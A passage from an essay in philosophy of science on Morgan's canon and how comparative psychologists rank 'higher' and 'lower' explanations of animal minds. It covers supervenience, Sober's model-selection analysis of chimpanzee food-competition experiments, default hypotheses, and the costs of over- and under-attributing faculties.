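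She also argued that we can't apply the principle with any confidence until we know how to divide a mind into processes. Suppose a rat learns to avoid a poisonous food and to press a lever for a reward. One researcher might explain both behaviors by one process, associative learning. Another might count two processes, because rats can link a taste with sickness that comes hours later but learn to press a lever much more easily if the reward comes at once. A third might explain both behaviors by one process, reasoning. The reasoning explanation then uses fewer processes than the associative one if the second researcher counted correctly, and the same number if the first did.

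Even if everyone agreed on how to count processes, having fewer of them is only one kind of simplicity. Heyes notes that an explanation can also be simpler because it is easier to understand, puts less load on memory, or explains similar behaviour in different species in the same way. An associative explanation might involve few processes but be hard to understand and put a heavy load on memory. Beckers and colleagues add that which explanation is simpler can depend on the range of species we consider. Psychologists now widely accept that association alone cannot explain human learning. They could explain learning in all other mammals by association, which keeps those explanations simple but requires a separate theory for humans, or they could use one richer theory for every mammal.

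A defender of the sophistication reading could reply to Meketa that we can rank functions without counting processes. We know without counting parts that a lorry can carry more than a bicycle, and we might know in the same way that planning a journey is more sophisticated than following a familiar route. This reply seems right when the difference in function is large, but it doesn't help with closer cases, such as the two model birds, and it gives no reason to start with the less sophisticated process.

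Voudouris (2026), in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, finds a more limited use for simplicity. He agrees that the available definitions of cognitive simplicity contradict one another and have other problems. But scientists often find it useful to make assumptions that may be false, and assuming that a process is simple can help researchers think of new hypotheses. The stress model of the jays shows how productive this can be. Voudouris does not think simplicity should play any part in choosing between hypotheses.

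Tobias Starzak, whose article prompted Mercado's commentary, made a more general case against the canon. Starzak argued that the canon is valid only if we can say clearly what makes one process higher than another and can justify a general preference for explanations that use the lower one. Starzak examined several interpretations of the scale and several ways to justify them, concluded that none meets both conditions, and extended the argument to all possible interpretations. According to Mercado, Starzak proposed replacing the canon with principles that all sciences share, such as preferring the explanation best supported by the evidence.

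The two conditions are hard to meet together. Sober's criterion is clear, but a mechanism's ability to do more than another is no reason to think that a given animal lacks it. Knowing that the mechanism was rare would give us a reason, but sophisticated mechanisms can be common. We could instead define the lower process as the one that the evidence makes more probable, which would always give us a reason to prefer it. But thoughts about thoughts would then rank below habit in any species where the evidence favoured them, and we would need to weigh the evidence before we could use the scale.

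Starzak's claim about every possible interpretation is harder to establish than the claims about particular ones, because someone may yet think of a better criterion. But critics don't need it to reject a general preference for lower explanations. They need only some cases where background knowledge favours the higher explanation, and there may be such cases among close relatives of humans.

### Ranking one pair at a time

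Someone who accepts these criticisms could give up the general rule and rank only particular pairs of processes. Halina goes partway by restricting the canon to cases where there is good evidence for the simpler capacity. The two explanations of Horner's experiment can be compared without defining association in general, because Heyes describes what the chimpanzees would have to represent on each. Beckers and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers from opposing camps design experiments together. They discuss a proposal by Dwyer and Michael Waldmann to test one aspect of one theory of inference against specified associative alternatives, without trying to settle whether animals reason or associate.

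Some pairs have a clear order. Beckers and colleagues point out that associative theories do not specify *how* two events are connected. A dog with only an association between lifting a latch and an open gate expects the gate to open when it lifts the latch. A dog that also represents the lifting as the cause has the same expectation, plus a representation of how the two events are connected. Morgan drew a similar distinction between linking two things and perceiving the relation between them. The Maltese terrier example has the same kind of order, since a real lie would have added a thought about the diners to the learned routine.

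In many disputed pairs, though, the more sophisticated explanation replaces the other one instead of adding to it. A chimpanzee who cares about her partner need not like the sound of paper, and a bird that replays its past need not link places with hunger. We may still feel that caring is more sophisticated than liking a noise, but we again need a criterion for sophistication.

A clear order can help researchers design experiments. Buckner points out that if a higher mechanism gives an animal extra capacities, researchers can put the animal in a situation where those capacities should show. Whether they appear is then evidence for or against the higher explanation, though researchers can't tell from the order which result to expect. The order is clearest where the higher process includes the lower one, and there "more sophisticated" means little more than having everything the lower process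 has, plus something else.

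## Does "higher" mean dependent on something lower?

Some pairs of faculties have a clear order because one includes the other. For example, representing a cause includes linking two events. The dependence reading defines "higher" by this kind of order, so one faculty is higher than another if having it requires having the other. An observer who knows whether an animal could have one faculty without the other can rank the two without knowing when either evolved.

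This reading does not rank every pair of abilities. Sober's ants and plovers each have an ability that the other lacks, so neither ability is higher. The canon can still be used despite such gaps, because it only requires a ranking of the explanations that compete in a particular case. But it can't be applied when those explanations are unranked, as with the two accounts of Horner's chimpanzees.

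Steward offers a looser version that covers more cases. She suggests we regard an explanation as higher because of what it implies about the animal's other capacities. Lower processes, in her words, carry "fewer commitments to further abilities". A spider that spins its web by instinct need not have many other ways to get a meal, and if the web fails, it is unlikely to invent a new kind of trap. New Caledonian crows can combine parts of mechanisms they already know to solve a new one, which suggests they can assess a situation on the spot, though not that they can do arithmetic or have a sense of self.

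These commitments are expectations that can turn out to be wrong. Steward remarks that we are probably less inclined than Morgan to take reasoning as a sign of conscious thought, because we have seen machines calculate and draw inferences. Even if two abilities always occur together in humans, one may occur without the other elsewhere, so a ranking by dependence needs an explanation of why one faculty requires the other.

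### Entailment, prerequisites and supervenience

The strictest form of dependence is logical entailment, as when being a brother entails being a sibling. If representing a cause entails linking two events, then representing a cause is the higher of the two faculties in any creature that has it.

A causal prerequisite helps to produce or sustain a faculty. Most children need to hear speech in order to learn to speak, but someone who goes deaf at ten can still talk, so speaking does not entail being able to hear. Other prerequisites must stay in place, as when someone doing a long sum in their head has to remember the intermediate results. The order Morgan describes, in which we attend to particular relations before we generalise about them, looks causal. Clatterbuck and Sober treat the further claim that humans also *keep* the lower faculties as one of the foundations of his argument.

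One set of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of shapes and colours as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the painting's microphysical properties. The painting's auction price does not supervene on those properties, because the copy is worth much less.

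Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that when people say one thing holds "in virtue of" another, they sometimes mean that the second caused the first, but often that the second constitutes the first at the same moment. For example, the arrangement of pigment molecules on a canvas makes up a blue rectangle rather than causing one to appear later. A causal prerequisite, by contrast, can come years before the faculty it makes possible.

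Supervenience and entailment also work in opposite directions. If understanding latches entails being able to form habits, then the higher faculty guarantees the lower one. If understanding supervenes on habit, then the lower faculty determines whether the higher one is present. Entailment therefore allows two dogs to have exactly the same habits when only one understands latches, just as two people can both be siblings when only one is a brother. Supervenience rules this out, because the dogs would differ in the higher faculty without differing in the lower one.

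Supervenience does not always produce a ranking. The surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume, and its volume supervenes on its surface area. To rank faculties, we would need supervenience in one direction only. Many philosophers think that the mental supervenes on the physical but not the reverse. A washing machine and a paper bag, for example, are mentally alike, since neither has a mind, but physically very different.

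None of these relations is defined by ancestry, so each could in principle order a machine's faculties, if those faculties depended on one another in the same way.

### Did Morgan have an idea of supervenience?

Allen-Hermanson's *Morgan's Canon Revisited* (2005) suggests that Morgan's distinction between higher and lower faculties contains an early version of this idea of dependence. The best support may come from Morgan's chronometer example, in which he infers similar minds from similar works. That inference would be safe if minds could not differ without a difference in the works, here the brain. But this relates minds to brains, and gives no reason to rank habit below reason, since both are mental.

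Morgan's method of variation also counts against supervenience between faculties, because it allows two animals to have the same amounts of the lowest and middle faculties but different amounts of the highest. A defender of Allen-Hermanson could reply that the two animals' lower faculties might differ in some way other than amount, though Morgan does not say that they must differ.

Morgan used the word "supervene" in 1923 for the relation between emergent properties and the simpler ones they arise from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used it in essentially its everyday sense of arriving as something extra, as when a fever supervenes on an injury. He thought emergent properties were additional to their base and arose from it unpredictably. This weakens the case for crediting him with the modern concept of supervenience but does not refute it. An unpredictable effect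 might still appear whenever the same base does, and philosophers have often asserted supervenience without using the word.

Supervenience would make a poor scale for the canon, whatever Morgan believed. Allen-Hermanson sees nothing incoherent in extending the canon so that we prefer non-mental explanations to psychological ones. Steward objects that a non-mental explanation is always available. Millions of people leave home each morning because they intend to earn money, but a physiologist could also explain their movements by activity in the motor cortex. If we always had to prefer the lower explanation, we would give up psychological explanations even for humans.

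Steward considers the reply that these explanations do not compete, because one explains an action and the other explains bodily movements. She accepts this for people going to work. But with animals, the dispute is often about whether there is an action to explain. When an Australian jewel beetle mounts a beer bottle, it may be trying to mate with what it takes for a female, or features of the bottle may have triggered its movements mechanically. An observer who describes the event as an attempt to mate has already chosen the psychological explanation.

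Allen-Hermanson concludes that the canon has nothing useful to offer the study of animal minds. The other two forms of dependence at least avoid Steward's objection, because a lower faculty such as habit can fail to explain what an animal does.

### "At least" and "only"

Orders of intentionality provide a ranking by dependence that is precise enough to analyze with probability theory. Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* starts the ranking at zero-order, which describes something with no mental states, such as a thermostat.

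Sober adopts the usual assumption that anything with second-order states also has first-order ones. The definitions do not guarantee this, since they specify only what each thought is about. But it is hard to see how a dog could think that its owner sees a hole if it could not think about holes. Given the assumption, the claim that an animal has second-order intentionality entails that it has first-order intentionality, and a claim can never be more probable than something it entails. For any evidence E,

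Pr(at least second-order | E) ≤ Pr(at least first-order | E).

Similarly, a basket can never be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. If first-order states were only a causal prerequisite for second-order ones, an animal might be more likely to have second-order states than first-order ones, because it could lose its first-order states after acquiring second-order ones.

The lower attribution is always at least as probable as the higher one, but this doesn't prove the canon. In a group of 100 systems, for example, 10 might have no mental states, 30 only first-order states, and 60 both first-order and second-order states.

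| | Zero-order | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with at least this order | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Systems with exactly this as their highest order | 10 | 30 | 60 |

From left to right, the "exactly" counts rise, but the "at least" counts must fall because every system in one column is also in the columns to its left. A randomly chosen system has a 90 per cent chance of having at least first-order states, but only a 30 per cent chance of having first-order states and nothing higher.

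Evidence can change the "exactly" counts in either direction, but it cannot reverse the order of the "at least" counts. Suppose that 54 of the 60 systems with both orders show a certain behaviour, along with 3 of the 30 that have only first-order states and none of the rest. All 57 systems that show it have at least first-order states, and 54 have at least second-order states, so the lower attribution is still more probable even though most of these systems have the higher faculty.

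Applying the canon means choosing between hypotheses that exclude each other. A researcher who credits chimpanzees with thoughts about minds already agrees that they have thoughts about the world. The dispute is over whether they have *only* those. Saying that they have at least first-order thoughts is safe because it leaves that question open, but saying that they have only first-order thoughts denies them thoughts about minds, and a denial can be wrong just as an attribution can. The inequality therefore gives some support to an observer who credits an animal with first-order states and has no opinion about the rest, but none to one who accepts the lower explanation and rejects the higher one.

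Sober concludes that a probabilistic version of the canon would need a different inequality, in which an organism is less likely from the outset to have both orders of mental states than to have only first-order states, and less likely to have only first-order states than to have none. In the imagined population, these probabilities run in the opposite order. Sober argues that the inequality can't simply be postulated and needs empirical support, either from a well-confirmed theory or from data on how many organisms have each order.

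### A score for simplicity

Sober then tries to justify preferring lower explanations without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. He uses model selection, a branch of statistics that compares models by how well they are likely to predict new data. These models contain adjustable parameters, which are numbers whose values are set by fitting the model to observations.

He introduces the method with invented figures for lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people. There are 50 cases among smokers exposed to asbestos, 30 among other smokers, 20 among non-smokers exposed to asbestos and 3 among other non-smokers. A model with four parameters can match all four numbers exactly. One parameter is the baseline risk, two are the extra risks from smoking and from asbestos, and the last is any further effect of combining them. A simpler model leaves out the last parameter and adds the two extra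 risks to the baseline.

The more complex model always fits the old data at least as well, but part of what it fits may be chance. If we sampled another 4,000 people, the numbers would come out slightly differently, and a model that had matched every accident of the first sample might predict them worse. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, we can estimate a model's predictive accuracy without bias by

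score = log Pr(data | best-fitted model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and the best-fitted model is the version whose parameters make the data most probable. A higher score is better. (Statisticians usually multiply this quantity by −2, which makes lower scores better but does not change the ranking.)

In the lung cancer example, the extra parameter improves the log-likelihood by less than 0.1 but carries a one-point penalty, so the model that just adds the risks has the better score. Models that leave out either smoking or asbestos fit so badly that they score worse despite having fewer parameters. The score therefore weighs simplicity against fit at a set rate, rather than using simplicity only to break ties.

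A model with smoking as the only cause and a model with asbestos as the only cause each have two parameters, so neither is simpler. As Sober puts it, "Higher and lower kinds of causes don't matter." Even the number of causes matters only if it changes the number of parameters. A model in which dozens of genes affect an animal's chance of survival can still have only two parameters, one for the baseline and one for the effect of a favourable copy of a gene, if every such copy has the same effect.

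From this, Sober derives a limited version of the canon. Suppose one model uses n parameters for first-order states, and another uses the same n parameters plus m more for second-order states. If both fit equally well, the first model scores better. This covers cases where the higher explanation keeps all of the lower one and adds to it. But if second-order states let us drop some first-order parameters, the higher explanation may be simpler.

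### Hidden food and a dominant chimpanzee

Sober applies this to experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000 and 2001, in which a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for food. In one experiment, a piece of food lay in the open and another lay behind an opaque barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. When the barrier was transparent, they showed no preference for the food behind it.

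Other experiments varied who had watched the experimenters place the food. Subordinates took food more often if the dominant they were competing with had not watched, even if a different dominant had. This makes their behaviour harder to explain by a simple rule against touching food that any dominant had seen. Hare and colleagues concluded that subordinates form beliefs about what the dominant has and has not seen.

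Sober's second-order model has two parameters. The subordinate takes the food with probability p if it believes the dominant did not see the food, and with probability q if it believes the dominant did. His first-order model has six parameters, because it treats opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence separately and needs two probabilities for each. The table shows how the parameters apply, with invented results for 100 trials in each situation.

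| What the subordinate believes | Times it took the food | Second-order model | First-order model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opaque barrier is in the way | 70 | p | p₁ |
| No opaque barrier is in the way | 40 | q | q₁ |
| A transparent barrier is in the way | 38 | q | p₂ |
| No transparent barrier is in the way | 42 | q | q₂ |
| The dominant was absent when the food was placed | 64 | p | p₃ |
| The dominant was present when the food was placed | 36 | q | q₃ |

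The first-order model can match all six rows. The second-order model has only one probability for the two p rows, which fits best at 0.67, and one for the four q rows, which fits best at 0.39. If the trials are independent, the log-likelihoods are about −393.5 for the first-order model and −394.3 for the second-order model. Subtracting one for each fitted probability, six for the first-order model and two for the second-order model, gives scores of −399.5 and −396.3. The second-order model, which is the higher explanation, therefore scores better.

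Because the models differ by four parameters, the lower, first-order model wins only if its log-likelihood exceeds the other's by more than four units. With natural logarithms, this means that it must make the data more than about 55 times as probable. It would win if, for example, the subordinates had taken the food 80 times when there was an opaque barrier and 54 times when the dominant had been absent. A single value of p would then fit both rows badly, and the first-order model's advantage in fit would grow to about 8.2 units.

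The second-order model has an advantage only when experiments are combined. If Hare and colleagues had run just the experiment with the opaque barrier, each model would have needed two parameters, so neither would have been simpler. Each new kind of experiment that requires two more first-order parameters, but no new second-order ones, raises the threshold by two.

To calculate these scores, a researcher must estimate the effects of beliefs that nobody can observe. Sober therefore assumes that the physical situation and the animal's other mental states determine what it believes. When there is an opaque barrier, the subordinate always believes the barrier is there, and in the second-order model it also always believes that the dominant cannot see the food. Real chimpanzees presumably make mistakes, but Sober sees no other way to estimate the parameters, and he makes the same assumption for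 both models.

A better score also does not prove that chimpanzees have second-order beliefs. Akaike's method estimates predictive accuracy, and Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. He adds that the score also estimates how close the fitted model is to the truth.

### Does the higher model hide its first-order steps?

The subordinate cannot directly perceive that the dominant has not seen the food. It has to infer this from noticing a barrier or remembering that the dominant was absent. A defender of the canon can therefore object that the second-order model requires all the first-order beliefs in the rival model, plus a belief about seeing. On this view, the second-order model has only two parameters because Sober did not count the earlier steps.

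Sober replies that a model does not need a parameter for everything it presupposes. Animals with minds need energy from food, but psychologists do not add parameters for digestion to every model of belief. He also considers a model that includes the first-order steps. If each situation always produces the right first-order belief, and each of those beliefs always produces the right second-order belief, these links have no adjustable values, so the only parameters left are p and q. He admits that it may seem strange for a model with more beliefs to be simpler, but the same thing happened with the genes.

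Sober also argues that the objection would exclude too much if applied generally. Someone could equally insist that any model with beliefs must include a parameter for every physical process behind them. Introducing beliefs could then never simplify an account of behaviour, and he thinks we should not rule out such simplification in advance.

These replies succeed against the charge of miscounting, but a defender of the first-order model can use the same method. Sober says he has no stake in his first-order model being the best one, and it is easy to improve. Neither food behind a transparent barrier nor food in the open has an opaque barrier in front of it, so one parameter could cover the three rows that concern them, leaving the model with four parameters. With the original invented results, the second-order model would still do better, but by only about 1.3 units instead of 3.2.

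A sceptic could go further and suppose that subordinates track whether there has been a clear line between this dominant's eyes and the food. This belief is first-order because it is about eyes, barriers and positions, not about what anyone sees or knows. It divides the six rows in the same way as the belief about seeing and needs only two parameters, so the two models fit equally well and get the same score. The higher model had its advantage because it used one inner state to cover several situations, and a first-order state can sometimes do that as well.

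This is close to what researchers call the logical problem. A chimpanzee could work out what others see only by using observable cues, and it might instead respond to those cues directly. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that crediting chimpanzees with concepts of mental states adds neither explanatory power nor economy, and that more experiments of the same kind will not help. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, says that comparative psychologists badly need advice on the problem, and discusses Sober's later proposal for identifying the mechanism behind the chimpanzees' behaviour. That proposal would still leave open whether the mechanism involved thoughts about minds.

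In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, Clatterbuck (2015) agrees that Sober's argument does not adequately answer the logical problem, and proposes applying model selection to the chimpanzees' own models of behaviour. A subordinate chimpanzee has to predict what others will do from a limited number of past encounters. If it used a separate rule for every kind of barrier and absence, it would have few experiences to learn each rule from, and chance events could mislead it. Grouping the situations by what the dominant has seen would let it learn from all of them together. Clatterbuck concludes that models that include mental states could give chimpanzees an adaptive advantage.

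An animal that tracked clear lines would have the same advantage with Hare's barriers. It would lose that advantage if the dominant could also find out about the food in other ways, such as hearing it drop. The belief that the dominant knows where the food is could cover all these cases, while the sceptic would need to add a new first-order condition for each case or find a physical description that fits them all.

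## Is "lower" only a label for the default hypothesis?

A sceptic can always explain what chimpanzees do by adding more first-order conditions. If the lower explanation is the default, the sceptic doesn't have to show that it is older, simpler or more probable than its rival, only that nobody has ruled it out. On the default reading, "lower" refers only to this privilege, so calling trial and error the lower explanation of Tony's trick just means that anyone who thinks Tony understands the latch has to produce the evidence.

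Courts use a default of this kind when they presume that a defendant is innocent, and they don't need a scale that ranks innocence below guilt. But in court the presumption always goes to the defendant, whereas users of the canon have to choose a default for each new pair of explanations. If "lower" just means "default", the canon amounts to "keep the default explanation until evidence displaces it", and a researcher can't tell from this whether the default explanation of Tony's behavior should be habit or understanding.

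One solution is to presume that the disputed faculty is absent. This works when one explanation contains the other. If the question is whether chimpanzees think about minds as well as about the world, presuming absence leaves them with thoughts about the world. But Horner's chimpanzees may have liked the sound of rustling paper or cared about their partners. Presuming that they did neither leaves their choices unexplained, and presuming the absence of only one requires a reason for choosing it. Presuming absence therefore gives a default only where the dependence reading already gives an order. In other cases the default has to come from another ranking, from the evidence so far, or from the consequences of being wrong.

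### When the data do not decide

Fitzpatrick finds four versions of the canon in the literature, which differ in how strongly they favor the lower explanation. The table compares the strictest form of each with evidentialism, the rule he proposes instead.

| Version | Both explanations fit equally well | The higher one fits better, but the lower one is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Accept the lower | Accept the lower |
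| Conservative | Accept the lower for now | Accept the lower for now |
| Restraining | Do not accept the higher | Do not accept the higher |
| Cautionary | No ruling, only a warning | No ruling, only a warning |
| Evidentialism | Accept neither | Accept the higher |

The prohibitive version is the behaviourists' ban on cognitive explanations of animal behaviour. Some behaviourists claimed Morgan as a forefather. The ban is not strictly a default, because no evidence could displace it. Its defenders argue that nobody can observe an animal's mental processes, or that we can describe them only in human terms. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody can observe quarks directly either, and that a functional definition of a mental process need not refer to humans.

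Steward complains that scientists have stretched the canon well beyond its proper setting. Morgan ranked instinct below intelligence and intelligence below reason, and all three were mental. Romanes had distinguished instinct from reflex by "the element of mind", and Steward sees every reason to think that Morgan agreed. Morgan was therefore asking observers to choose between mental processes, but later scientists used his rule to prefer reflexes and other mechanical responses to anything mental. Morgan himself had asked readers to believe that he wanted neither to overstate nor to understate animals' minds.

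Steward is persuasive about what Morgan meant, but his canon could still have good uses he never intended. The case against extending it depends more on her other argument, that a non-mental explanation is always available, even for why people go to work.

### Dancing bees and calling rats

Most explicit statements of the canon are conservative. Fitzpatrick quotes the psychologists Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall, who wrote in 2006 that without clear evidence of a more complex process, the canon obliges us to assume that the animal did not use one. He argues that if researchers treat this conclusion as final, they will stop working on a question that the data have not answered, and that even if they treat it as provisional, they are accepting an explanation that the data support no better than its rival. He thinks few people who state the rule would follow it this far, but he counts Carruthers's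 denial of metacognition in animals as a case of someone doing so. He calls this kind of reasoning "armchair denialism", because it allows researchers to reject a higher explanation merely by thinking of a possible lower one.

A defender might use the canon only to break ties between hypotheses that the total evidence supports equally. Steward doubts that such ties ever occur. Even if they do, she sees no reason to break them when we could admit that we don't know.

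Fitzpatrick's main historical example against the conservative version is Karl von Frisch's work on honeybees. A bee returning to the hive after finding food runs in a figure of eight, waggling as it crosses the middle. The angle between the waggle run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, the length of the run indicates how far away the food is, and the vigour of the dance indicates how good it is. Von Frisch needed decades to establish that bees communicate through this dance. During that time, a less sophisticated explanation was available, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, and critics continued to defend an explanation based on smell after he published. Fitzpatrick suspects that the dance language might have gone undiscovered if von Frisch had accepted the lower explanation at the start.

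The example shows that a lower explanation can survive for many years and still be wrong. It is weaker evidence that the canon holds research back, because a scientist can accept the scent explanation for now and still spend decades trying to overturn it. Historians are also less likely to remember the scientists who pursued equally bold ideas and found nothing. The dance may not require a higher faculty in Morgan's sense either, since bees might perform and follow it by instinct. The case is therefore clearer evidence against a canon that ranks explanations by sophistication than against Morgan's own.

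Steward adds a case in which she thinks researchers reasoned as the canon recommends. Infant rats make ultrasonic calls when removed from the nest, and some investigators had interpreted these as cries of distress. In 2000 Mark Blumberg and colleagues tested another idea, that the sound is a by-product of the pup squeezing its abdomen to push blood back to the heart. Extreme cold and the drug clonidine both slow the heart, and pups make the sound under either condition. In the experiment, clonidine increased both the sound and the flow of blood back to the heart. The researchers reported "strong, direct support" for their hypothesis and warned of the pitfalls of anthropomorphic interpretation.

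Steward accepts that the result makes the by-product hypothesis more likely than it was. She denies that it makes the hypothesis more likely than distress as an explanation of why isolated pups call. That seems right, because the calls of a pup on clonidine are weak evidence about why a pup without the drug calls when it is alone. Both explanations could be true if distress makes a pup squeeze its abdomen. A better test would isolate pups while keeping them warm and their circulation steady. If they still called, that would count heavily against the by-product hypothesis.

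### Does the canon make experiments better?

The restraining version avoids these problems, because a researcher who withholds the higher explanation does not have to accept the lower one. Fitzpatrick suspects that many people who state the conservative version have this one in mind. But he objects that it can be too demanding. A 1998 textbook by Aubrey Manning and Marian Dawkins, for example, advises against accepting that honeybees have certain capacities "before eliminating every other possibility". Scientists can almost never do that, and can usually only make the alternatives implausible.

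Sceptics about chimpanzee mindreading often make a similar demand, which Halina (2015) calls the "alternative-hypothesis objection" in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*. They hold that if a hypothesis without mindreading can explain an experiment's results, those results are not good evidence of mindreading. But a wet street is good evidence of rain, even though a burst pipe could also have wet it.

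The best-known recent defence of the canon is that it improves research. Karin-D'Arcy (2005) writes in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* that it "forces one to dig deeper when designing experiments". She applies it to studies in which chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom can see them. These studies run into the logical problem, because a chimpanzee that begs from the person whose eyes are showing may have learned only that such people respond more often.

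In a more informative test, one person had their back to the chimpanzee but looked over their shoulder with open eyes, while the other faced the chimpanzee with closed eyes. The chimpanzees preferred to beg from the person facing them, who could not see. Karin-D'Arcy infers that they were using a rule about which way a person's body faces.

She is right that correct choices would have proved little, and looking for a lower explanation is a good way to notice that. But the canon gives researchers no similar reason to question a failure. A chimpanzee might understand that people see things and still fail this test because it judges which way they are looking by the position of their chest. To test the lower explanation as severely as the higher one, a researcher would have to rule that out.

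Fitzpatrick asks why psychologists should feel this pressure in only one direction. For much of the twentieth century, many of them assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, and they too needed to investigate further.

Karin-D'Arcy could answer that the main bias does run in one direction. She argues that people automatically interpret behaviour in terms of intentions because this helped our ancestors predict one another, whether or not it revealed the real causes of what they did. Steward agrees that people probably have such a bias, and mentions the gods, fairies and ghosts they have invented to explain events. But she denies that the best way to compensate for one bias is to introduce another.

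Sometimes it is. We can correct scales that read two kilograms too heavy by subtracting two kilograms, but nobody knows how large the error is in judgments about animals, or whether it persists in researchers who learned the canon as students. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner also describes a bias in the other direction, "anthropofabulation", in which people judge animals against an exaggerated idea of what humans normally do. For example, Povinelli and his colleagues require a chimpanzee to represent mental states abstractly across many different situations, but Povinelli has conceded that people seldom rely on this ability in everyday life. Buckner notes that the canon does not protect against this bias.

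Karin-D'Arcy's own default also depends on ranking capacities, in her case by how widespread they are. She thinks the idea of a psychological scale is flawed and would replace "lower" and "higher" with "common" and "specialised". The default explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour would then be a process shared by primates or mammals in general.

In the cautionary version, the canon is only a warning, which a lecturer might illustrate with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Fitzpatrick doesn't object to such warnings, but he does object that students rarely hear a matching one about denying animals faculties they have. He thinks this has been extremely damaging to the field.

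### What each kind of error costs

Sober accepts that the canon reduces the chance of over-attribution (crediting an animal with a faculty it lacks), but argues that this is not enough to justify the canon. A rule that encouraged people to treat animals as human would reduce the chance of under-attribution (denying an animal a faculty it has), and that would not be enough to justify the rule either.

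Suppose that 60 species out of 100 have some faculty, and the evidence does not show which. An observer who denies it to all of them makes no over-attributions but 60 under-attributions. An observer who credits all of them makes no under-attributions but 40 over-attributions. Each has a perfect record on one kind of error. (An observer who declines to judge makes neither, but has nothing to tell anyone about any of the species.)

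To choose between crediting and denying, we need to know how likely the animal is to have the faculty and how bad each error would be. If p is the probability that it has the faculty, crediting it has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of over-attribution / (cost of over-attribution + cost of under-attribution).

If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If over-attribution is four times as bad, it rises to 0.8, and if under-attribution is four times as bad, it falls to 0.2. Comparing how bad the errors are can therefore supply a default without ranking faculties, but the default will sometimes be the higher explanation.

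Morgan briefly considered whether ungenerous interpretations do harm. He thought that an ungenerous view of a neighbour's motives could do the neighbour "grave social wrong", but that an ungenerous view of an animal's faculties "can hardly be said to be open to like practical consequences". This is true in a narrow sense. Animals have no reputation to lose, and Morgan did Tony no harm by denying that he understood latches. A generous interpretation might even have hurt the Maltese terrier, by crediting it with deceit.

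The case is different when the disputed faculty is the ability to suffer. Steward points out that if animals are complex automata, people need to worry less about farming methods, animal experiments and habitat destruction. Isolating rat pups in a laboratory is much harder to justify if the pups are in distress than if their calls are a by-product of blood circulation. Steward also warns that a rule that seems methodologically cautious may protect the prejudices most useful to us.

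Morgan might have replied that he was writing about science. He was content for farmers and gamekeepers to keep their rough interpretations, so he may not have expected the canon to affect how anyone treated animals. But scientists decide how to treat the animals in their own laboratories, and farmers can read what scientists conclude. Because the consequences of a mistake depend on the faculty and on the decision someone has to make, they can't justify a single default for every faculty.

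### Is the absence of a faculty a null hypothesis?

Many researchers take their default from statistics. The null hypothesis of an experiment is usually that the factor under test made no difference. Experimenters typically accept a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true (a type I error), but a risk of 20 per cent or more of keeping one that is false (a type II error). If the null hypothesis is that chimpanzees lack some faculty, wrongly crediting them with it is a type I error, and wrongly denying that they have it is a type II error, which can look less serious.

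Andrews and Huss show that this argument uses "type II error" in two senses. The first is *failing to reject* a false null hypothesis. This is less serious than a type I error, because the researcher has only failed to make a true claim, but it doesn't entitle the researcher to say that chimpanzees lack the faculty. The second is *accepting* a false null hypothesis. The researcher has then made a false claim, as someone who over-attributes does, and neither error is methodologically worse. Andrews and Huss quote Povinelli and two colleagues, who wrote in 2008 that the ability to reinterpret the world in symbolic terms evolved only in our lineage, and that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". Failing to reject a null hypothesis cannot support that denial. In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), they conclude that researchers are sometimes biased against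 animals, but that the bias does not come from using the statistical method properly.

Statistics also doesn't settle which hypothesis should be the null. Andrews and Huss cite a textbook that recommends choosing a dull or disappointing outcome as the null. Some people would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds, but others would be amazed if such close relatives of ours lacked all of our psychological properties.

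Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, explain why a statistical null hypothesis deserves special treatment and a default about minds does not. Suppose a subordinate chimpanzee chooses the hidden piece of food in 15 trials out of 20. A chimpanzee choosing at random would do so at least that often only about 2 per cent of the time, so the experimenters reject the null hypothesis. They give it the benefit of the doubt because it represents noise, such as the effects of trial order and the position of the food, which they have tried to control. If noise alone could easily have produced the result, the experimenters have not detected an effect. If they had kept the null hypothesis, they would not have shown that noise explains how chimpanzees behave.

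Mindreading and behaviour-reading can both account for a preference for the hidden food, so rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't rule out either. Behaviour-reading is a claim about what caused the result and needs its own evidence. Bausman and Halina call it a "pseudo-null" because its defenders give it the privileges of a null hypothesis although it doesn't function as one. They add that even if apes can learn some behavioural rules, they may not have the particular rules needed to pass a given test.

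Mikhalevich (2015), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, would make the best-evidenced hypothesis the default instead of the most parsimonious one. This requires no scale of faculties, and the higher explanation would sometimes be the default. Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, objects that a hypothesis would then get the same privilege whether it wins "by an inch or a mile". A hypothesis with a probability of 0.51 would be as well protected as one with a probability of 0.99. The objection seems right, since researchers who know how strong the evidence is lose information by reducing it to a choice of default.

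Generous defaults have the same problem. One recent proposal was to presume modern minds in all species of *Homo*, the genus that includes modern humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals. *Advancing paleoanthropology beyond default nulls* (2025) rejects that presumption in favour of a more evidence-driven approach.

### What evidentialism gives up

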